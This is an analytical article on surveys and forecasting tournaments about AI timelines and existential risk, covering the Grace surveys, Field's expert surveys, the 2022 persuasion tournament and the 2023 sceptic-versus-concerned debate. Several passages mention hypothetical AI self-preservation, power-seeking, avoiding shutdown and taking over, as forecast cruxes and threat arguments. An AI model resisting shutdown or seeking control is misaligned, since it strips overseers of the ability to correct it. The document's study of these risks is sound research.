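The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues combine the answers to both formats into one forecast. This is a reasonable compromise, but the date depends on how they weigh the two formats. The survey would have reported a date ten years later if it had used only the fixed-years format, and seven years earlier if it had used only the other.

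Researchers did seem to expect human-level AI sooner after a year of fast progress, even though the dates they gave depended on how the question was framed. The later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was still shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement in both steps of turning survey answers into a curve. They first fit a continuous curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, and then pool the curves. Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, so in general it can't pass through all three points. It also rises towards 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that human-level AI may never be possible.

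Grace's team pools the curves by averaging everyone's probability for each year, so 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, not the date chosen by the median researcher. The two are easy to confuse. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, writes that 10% of experts in an earlier round answered 2026, but 2026 appears to be the year when the pooled forecast reached 10%.

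### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known framing effect on this subject comes from people who don't work in AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI, the median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another that gave example odds for improbable events. Without such examples, people may say 5% to mean "unlikely".

Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers may be less easily swayed than college graduates, since they work with numbers and know the subject. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, which is some evidence against the idea that researchers say 5% because they are unused to small probabilities. But this could also be because worried people spend more time thinking about AI risk.

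Changing the wording alone made much less difference. Grace's team used three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, one of which mentioned humans' inability to control AI. The medians were all 5% or 10%, and the share of people who gave at least a 10% chance ranged only from 41% to 51%. All three versions asked for the same form of answer and none gave example odds, so the similar results don't show that researchers' answers would have stayed the same under the change that shifted the college graduates' answers.

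Dietterich objected more broadly that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. Researchers at University College London avoided that problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the public warnings about existential risk. Both results can be accurate, because a person may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something more likely. Answers to an open question show which concerns come to mind, but they don't give planners a probability.

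### What the researchers had thought through

In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, and 10.3% about its social effects. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that the sample isn't full of people with an ideological interest in the subject. It also means most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't thought extensively about the question. The respondents know a lot about machine learning, but the speed of a takeoff also depends on economics, chip supply and how research organisations work.

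Severin Field surveyed AI experts' knowledge and beliefs in more detail. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Of those who gave their occupation, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through a fellowship programme. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, which is close to what an intelligence explosion would require.

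Field measured experts' familiarity with ideas from both AI safety and ordinary machine learning. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Field writes in his summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of the idea, but his detailed results show that 63% had at most heard of it and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% may refer to people who knew it well. Either way, most of the experts couldn't have explained one of the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI.

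They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them show the range of opinion:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
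| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. They also want AGI sooner and know less about AI safety. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wants more caution.

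The evidence that researchers fall into two groups is weaker than this suggests. Field's clusters are sets of correlated beliefs, and he linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held views from both sides. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

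The comparison between professions is even less reliable. All nine averages for safety researchers are consistent with seven respondents, and no more than about ten can have answered. Their strong disagreement with everyone else is plausible, but so few people, recruited largely through one fellowship, can't represent a profession.

Field's results still help to explain the even split on the intelligence explosion argument. Only 27% of his respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI. In a separate survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The argument begins with "if AI systems do nearly all research and development", so a researcher who doubts that current methods will ever get there could call the argument correct and still expect no explosion for a long time.

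Field later interviewed 25 AI researchers about AI that builds its own successors. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worry more about automating their own job than any other. Interviews can bring out reasons that a survey misses, but 25 people are too few to estimate how common a view is. The contrast with the surveys suggests that conference authors as a group may be a poor guide to what people working on the most advanced systems think.

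### Faster or slower

Researchers' preferences about the speed of AI progress may be changing more than their forecasts of a takeoff did. In 2023 Grace's team asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower". A survey reported by Tech Brew (2025) found that four in ten researchers thought AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. In that survey, 51% also said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, though the question included no date.

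By late 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes this result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The rise from 35% in 2023 is large and fits with three years of rapid progress, but differences between the questions could account for some of it. The 2023 question was about all AI progress and offered no option to stop. A researcher who wanted faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the largest models could have chosen "faster" in 2023 and "stop" in 2026 without changing their mind.

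## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts

Few of the researchers in Grace's surveys had thought extensively about when AI would overtake people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people to spend months forecasting threats to humanity, write out their reasons, and argue with people who disagreed. By the end, each group had heard the other's case, but the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

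### Stages and prizes

The tournament ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's later posts swap these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions, so there must have been more than 80. To find experts, the organisers wrote to university labs, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used the applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological risks.

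Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's stages. Participants first submitted forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, the merged teams read one another's forecasts and arguments, and everyone could revise a last time. People typically put in dozens of hours, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words in total.

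Every participant had to forecast the main risks, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would be settled in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded persuasion by paying participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

A prize for an accurate forecast about 2100 would come too late to motivate forecasters. The organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, as Tetlock and two co-authors had recommended that spring. Participants first gave their own long-run forecasts, with no reward, and then could win a prize for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

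Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that the institute's headline numbers are mostly the unpaid forecasts. The institute has also described the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true only indirectly. Asking people separately for their own forecast and for their prediction of the experts' forecast has an advantage over paying them only to match a panel. Someone who privately put extinction at 20% could report 20%, predict that the experts would say 3%, and lose no money by being honest. But their payment did not depend on how carefully they had worked out the 20%.

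### Estimates of AI risk

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the final medians for AI, with about 30 AI experts answering:

| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
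| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' forecasts of extinction differed most, in relative terms, for the nearest date. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight, though, because the experts' median was one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' was one in a million (0.0001%), and few people have a feel for the difference between probabilities that small.

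The two groups seem to agree more about how likely an AI catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median 2100 forecast for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe gives a rough chance of about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people.

The historical record gives a base rate for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, and experts and superforecasters both put its probability at about 0.004%. Experts therefore did not give higher probabilities than superforecasters for every unlikely event.

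### Dates for advanced AI

The tournament also asked when the first advanced AI would exist. To qualify, a single system had to meet roughly the standards of Metaculus's general AI question, except that it had to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge instead of building a model car (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, both for the nine AI experts who answered and for the roughly 23 experts of all kinds. Metaculus forecasters were already predicting 2040 on their harder general AI question.

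In another question, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between those figures reaches 50% around 2077, about 17 years after their date for advanced AI. They apparently considered his affirmation a harder condition to meet than passing the tests.

### What people said when asked directly

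In a closing survey held after the tournament, from November 2022 to February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 59 experts estimated the chances of AGI and transformative AI by 2070. AGI meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the world as much as that would. Transformative AI was defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median estimates were 13% for AGI and 3.75% for transformative AI, and the experts' were 25% and 16%.

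These answers are far more cautious than a median of 2060 suggests. A forecaster could consistently hold both views by expecting AI to pass exams and learn a video game decades before it can do most jobs cheaply. A planner who took "advanced AI by 2060" to mean an economic upheaval by 2060 would have badly misread the superforecasters.

The direct answers also have problems, because the survey paid nothing for accuracy and involved no discussion, and some answers contradict each other. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072, but only 26% gave it at least an even chance of arising by 2070.

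The questions about economic growth produced a plainer contradiction. The survey asked about the same event, growth above 15%, with a deadline of 2100 and without the label "transformative AI". The median fell from 3.75% to 3% among superforecasters and from 16% to 10% among experts, although the later deadline gave the event 30 more years to happen. A group's median can't fall if every member gives the later deadline at least as high a chance, so some people must have contradicted themselves, perhaps because the label made the event sound more likely. On Metaculus, by contrast, adding medians created a false contradiction.

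### Beliefs inferred from someone else's model

Participants also forecast how much developers would spend on the largest AI training runs and how quickly training would become more efficient. Entering these forecasts into a model published by Epoch AI gives a very different date for transformative AI. The model projects how much computing power developers will be able to use each year and compares this with an estimate of how much a transformative system would need.

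Hadshar put the participants' forecasts into Epoch's model. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch's default range, and that algorithms would become 23% to 58% more efficient each year, compared with at least 62%. The model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' forecasts and to 2052 with the experts'.

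An older model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power needed from comparisons with biology, gave a date of about 2080 with superforecasters' inputs. The chances by 2070 show how far the methods diverge:

| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, from Epoch's model | 53% | 65% |
| Computing power for transformative AI, from Cotra's model | about 35% | not given |
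| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI, asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |

Epoch's model, applied to the superforecasters' answers, gives a probability of transformative AI 14 times their direct forecast. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since transformative AI in the model means a system that performs a transformative task at human level, while the survey's definition requires extraordinary growth. But even their direct forecast for AGI is only a quarter of the model's figure.

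Most of the rest probably comes from inputs the participants never supplied. Hadshar kept Epoch's estimate of how much computing power is enough for transformative AI, which assumes that enough computing power will produce it. Many participants doubted this assumption. Their teams argued that the trends linking more computing power to better AI might break down, and that new breakthroughs would be needed.

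Suppose a superforecaster accepts the model's 53% chance that the computing power will be available by 2070. They would still reach 3.75% overall if they thought that computing power, once available, had a 7% chance of leading to growth above 15% in time (0.53 × 0.07 ≈ 0.037). The same calculation for experts gives about 25%. The inputs are medians from different questions, so these percentages are only illustrative.

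The inputs also fit the model only loosely. The efficiency figure came from a question about image classification, which wouldn't be a transformative system's main task. Hadshar warns against taking the model's dates as the forecasters' overall views. The exercise does show clearly which assumptions change Epoch's date, and the growth of spending changed it most.

### How far the forecasts moved

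The median AI expert's forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger told his interviewer that the change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent. He also thought news during the tournament might have contributed to the change, and he put little weight on the result.

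Views changed even less elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs".

During the tournament, the standard deviation of median estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% among the superforecasters and rose by 35% among the AI experts. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people could have caused their growing disagreement. The superforecasters' growing agreement is harder to dismiss, but it is no evidence that they had taken in the experts' arguments.

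Dropouts make all of these comparisons less reliable. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts started at 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried left, the median would fall from 6% to 2% even though nobody had changed their mind. Karger called the dropouts a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He was less concerned about the final numbers, because he thought the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

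### Who took part

The experts were volunteers who could spare four months, and 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts with fewer ties to that movement might have given lower estimates. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with.

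Karger accepts that this was a convenience sample but sees possible biases in both directions. The most worried experts may not have joined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He also points out that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier studies. This is limited reassurance, since people who worry about extinction may also have been more likely to answer those studies.

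The background material for the AI questions could also have influenced the answers. One critic counted seven earlier estimates of AI risk in it, four of them exactly 5%. An institute employee, replying to a related worry about question format, argued that most of the experts had already formed considered views and that superforecasters are used to probabilities. Nobody tested either group with a different format or a different list of estimates.

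### Thin engagement and weak incentives

McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have concentrated on a few cruxes, but the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to do more. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was just familiar hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. According to Astral Codex Ten's essay *The Extinction Tournament*, which quotes him at length, a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions probably isn't enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

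Other participants complained about having to argue in written comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous people. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls.

Karger agrees that the quality of the debates varied, and he compared some exchanges to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Often an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk and a superforecaster replied that they were just one philosopher's opinion. But Karger argues that critics can always say people should have spent longer, and that the tournament got more engagement than any earlier study of these risks. He would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates. The institute tested the explanation in 2023 with a longer debate about AI alone.

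Weak incentives are a less convincing explanation. Nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, which might tempt a forecaster to give a low number. Astral Codex Ten argues that the money was mostly for other things, and that nobody could expect much credit for being right about such small probabilities. A forecaster who put extinction by 2100 at 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance, and one who said 3% gave it 97%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

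In both groups, people who were better at the paid task of predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best fifth at this task put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. If people who do well at this task also predict the distant future more accurately, this is evidence for the lower estimates.

The pattern may have other causes, however. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate will often guess too high for everyone else. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate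 on the questions settled so far.

### Different starting assumptions

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggests that forecasters differ in how fragile they think the world is, though he adds that the risks themselves could be linked, for instance if AI makes biological weapons easier to build. A general belief that the world is fragile would be hard to change with an argument about AI.

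Participants' expectations of near-term AI progress explain surprisingly little of the difference in how much they worried about AI. The most worried third and the least worried third made similar short-run forecasts. They also agreed fairly well on how AI would score on three benchmarks in 2030.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive doesn't explain much of the gap either. When the closing survey asked people to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people gave for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. The comparison is rough because the survey didn't specify what would cause the extinction.

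Karger puts more weight on what AI would do to the economy. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100, and superforecasters gave less than 3%. But only five AI experts answered that question. When 23 of them answered it in the closing survey, their median was 5%, slightly above the superforecasters' 3%.

The teams' written arguments are probably a better guide. Those who gave low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. They also expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems. Those who gave high estimates expected people to hand control to AI because it would be efficient, and argued that a fast takeoff would leave few chances to correct a system with the wrong goals.

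When the institute called back a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them kept their original views. It might have been productive to ask them about takeoff speed, meaning how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman levels. McCluskey had wanted to discuss this, but none of the 59 questions covered when, or whether, superintelligence would arrive.

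## The 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Critics of the 2022 tournament said that its participants had too many questions and too little time to change one another's minds about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by paying 22 people to spend eight weeks on one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

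### Two camps of eleven

The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly but would argue constructively. They picked eleven sceptics from the tournament who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had written good rationales. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" camp, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found some through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

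An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity wouldn't count if the survivors rebuilt.

The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant worked 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading on the case for worrying about AI and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Everyone debated on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes.

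### Small moves

| Camp | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because of changes in the concerned camp, where six members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another member credited the discussions for a move from 65% to 55%, but had mainly changed their view of what a takeover would look like, having come to think that an AI might take over without killing everyone.

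Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. The sceptics' highest final forecast was 2%, just below the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%.

Some of the reasons forecasters gave show how little commitment they had to very small probabilities. One sceptic started at 0.000001%, then guessed that events over the next seven years had about an even chance of changing this forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later ought to raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten, and later did so again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

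### Scoring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, on which each participant spent about ten minutes. Four questions got about an hour each. All but one of the final 37 questions would resolve by around 2030.

For each crux, participants gave three probabilities:

u = chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100

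c = chance that the crux happens

a = chance of catastrophe if the crux happens

These fix the chance of catastrophe if the crux doesn't happen:

b = (u − c × a) / (1 − c)

The organisers asked people to revise answers that implied a negative b. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of answers because b was still impossible or was exactly 0% or 100%.

The first score, value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

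KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI = c × KL(a, u) + (1 − c) × KL(b, u)

With logarithms to base 10, this reproduces the published scores. The score is zero if neither answer would change the forecast. One example is a sceptic with the alias Eve in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's code and data. She saw a 15% chance of a wave of deadly and expensive cyberattacks that relied on AI, but put the risk of catastrophe at 3% with or without one.

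A concerned participant, Riley, gives a less trivial example. The crux was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley put the risk at 30%, the chance of the crux at 20%, and the risk if it happened at 15%. So b is (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.80, or 33.75%, and the score is:

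VOI = 0.20 × KL(0.15, 0.30) + 0.80 × KL(0.3375, 0.30)

VOI = 0.20 × 0.0265 + 0.80 × 0.0014 = 0.0064

The most informative question possible would be whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which scores 0.265 for someone who puts the probability at 30%. Riley's crux scores 0.0064, or 2.4% of that maximum.

The maximum score is 0.24 for someone who starts at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone who starts at 0.1%, so raw scores make almost any question look useless for a sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, but their formula still scores the second move nearly nine times as high. Percentages of the maximum compare the camps more fairly.

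The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much the answer would bring two people together. It adds the divergence in both directions to get the disagreement between them, D, then compares today's D with the one they can expect once the crux resolves:

D(p, q) = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

VOD = D now − [c* × D if the crux happens + (1 − c*) × D if it doesn't]

Here c* combines the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The question is a convergent crux if the score is positive, which means they will probably agree more, and a divergent crux if it is negative.

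The best convergent crux concerned METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are the numbers for the median pair, a concerned participant called Yael and a sceptic called Blake:

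| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if testers find the abilities | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| D between them | pooled: 22.17% | 0.4928 | 0.6961 | 0.4010 |

VOD = 0.4928 − (0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010) = 0.0264

The best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would, on average, close the gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters by about one percentage point. The gap is 22.7 points today, and would be about 30 if testers found the abilities and 19 if they didn't, for an expected gap of about 21.7. The published figure is 21.5, calculated by reducing 22.7 by 5.35%, the unrounded share of the starting disagreement that the question would close.

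Even this narrowing comes from Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely the crux is. With Yael's own probability of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's two conditional forecasts average out to the current one. The gap shrinks only with the pooled probability of 22%, which makes the reassuring outcome more likely than Yael thinks.

### The best cruxes for each camp

The table shows how much the median member of each camp would learn from seven of the questions, as a share of the maximum.

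| By 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Value to concerned | Value to sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
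| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each camp would learn most from a change of mind among people like its own members. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, and weren't just planning to follow their friends. Otherwise, the concerned camp would learn mostly from evidence about alignment, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technology and real cases of AI seeking power. The median member of either camp would learn nothing from government testing rules, AI-written apps or faster economic growth, though all three are common topics in public debate.

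Questions were more informative when chosen separately for each participant. Each person's most informative question scored a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned camp and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but people had different reasons for updating on it. Gus, a sceptic, would have raised their forecast from 0.5% to 5%, because the finding would mean that developers were building systems that are hard to control. Ume, who was concerned, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume doubted that testers would dare to let a dangerous system try such things in the open, so thought a system that demonstrated these abilities would probably be safe.

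Riley's question about alignment researchers was the most divergent crux. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it wouldn't have changed their forecasts. If the researchers halved their estimates, the camps would come closer, but both camps thought this unlikely. If they didn't, Riley would become more worried and the sceptics' forecasts would stay the same. In expectation, the median pair's disagreement would therefore grow by about 10%.

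These scores use each person's own probability that a crux will happen, so they don't account for how surprised that person might be. If the concerned camp's probability for the METR finding is right, the finding's value to the median sceptic is about 120 times higher, and it moves from eighth to second on the sceptics' list.

Two checks suggest that readers shouldn't rely heavily on the rankings. When the researchers simulated other groups of eleven by resampling the participants, the concerned camp's top few questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. Participants also answered one question twice, about AI causing two disasters of increasing size. With about ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. With about an hour, the figure was 17%, which was below the camp's usual forecast,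 so the event now lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it.

### Engagement and expertise

After the 2023 debate, both camps listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Sceptics could explain why alignment may be difficult and why companies may cut corners. This is evidence against the idea that the disagreement in the tournament lasted because the two sides hadn't understood each other.

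Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because the researchers judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had described their arguments fairly. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. The median sceptic also worked more than twice as long as the median concerned participant. The study is therefore better evidence that sceptics can spend two weeks' full-time work on the case for AI risk and remain sceptical than of how the concerned camp would respond to a similar effort.

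The debate more clearly addresses the complaint that the tournament lacked real experts on AI risk. People who fund AI safety work recommended the concerned forecasters, and the sceptics could also question outside specialists. The sceptics' estimate of the risk still ended at 0.12%. But only two of the eleven sceptics were domain experts, so the study provides little evidence about AI researchers who doubt the risk for technical reasons.

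### Near-term expectations

The camps disagree about the risk even when they assume the same near-term events, so different expectations about AI in the next few years don't explain most of their disagreement. If METR made its finding, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%, up from 0.1%, while the median concerned participant would put it at 25%. The camps also disagreed about how likely the finding was (1% against 25%), but settling that would leave most of the gap between their risk estimates.

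Arithmetic partly explains why each crux has a small effect. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore expect most near-term news to hardly change their forecasts.

The study may also understate what could be learned by 2030. Nobody forecast combinations of cruxes, so it can't show how several surprises at once would affect participants' views. Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. When asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a concerned forecaster may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality in a laboratory test. They might react in the same way to the actual event.

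### Two ways of reasoning

The remaining difference is in how the camps reason. Teshi, a concerned participant, described it as "default-success" against "default-failure". Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. Each camp then multiplied the probabilities of the things on its list.

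An invented example shows how much the estimated risk can depend on whether forecasters list the steps to extinction or the steps to survival. If extinction takes five steps and each has a one-in-four chance, given the ones before, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival takes four successes and each has a 93% chance, given the ones before, the chance of survival is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, so the risk is 25%. These risks match the two camps' starting medians, and no single step in either list looks unreasonable. Both products come out too low if people ignore the earlier steps when estimating each chance, because an AI that has already escaped control is more likely to get through the later steps, and a society that has solved one safety problem is more likely to solve the next.

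The camps also trusted different evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted long, untested theoretical arguments. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, and thought that base rates from ordinary technologies were a poor guide to AI. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

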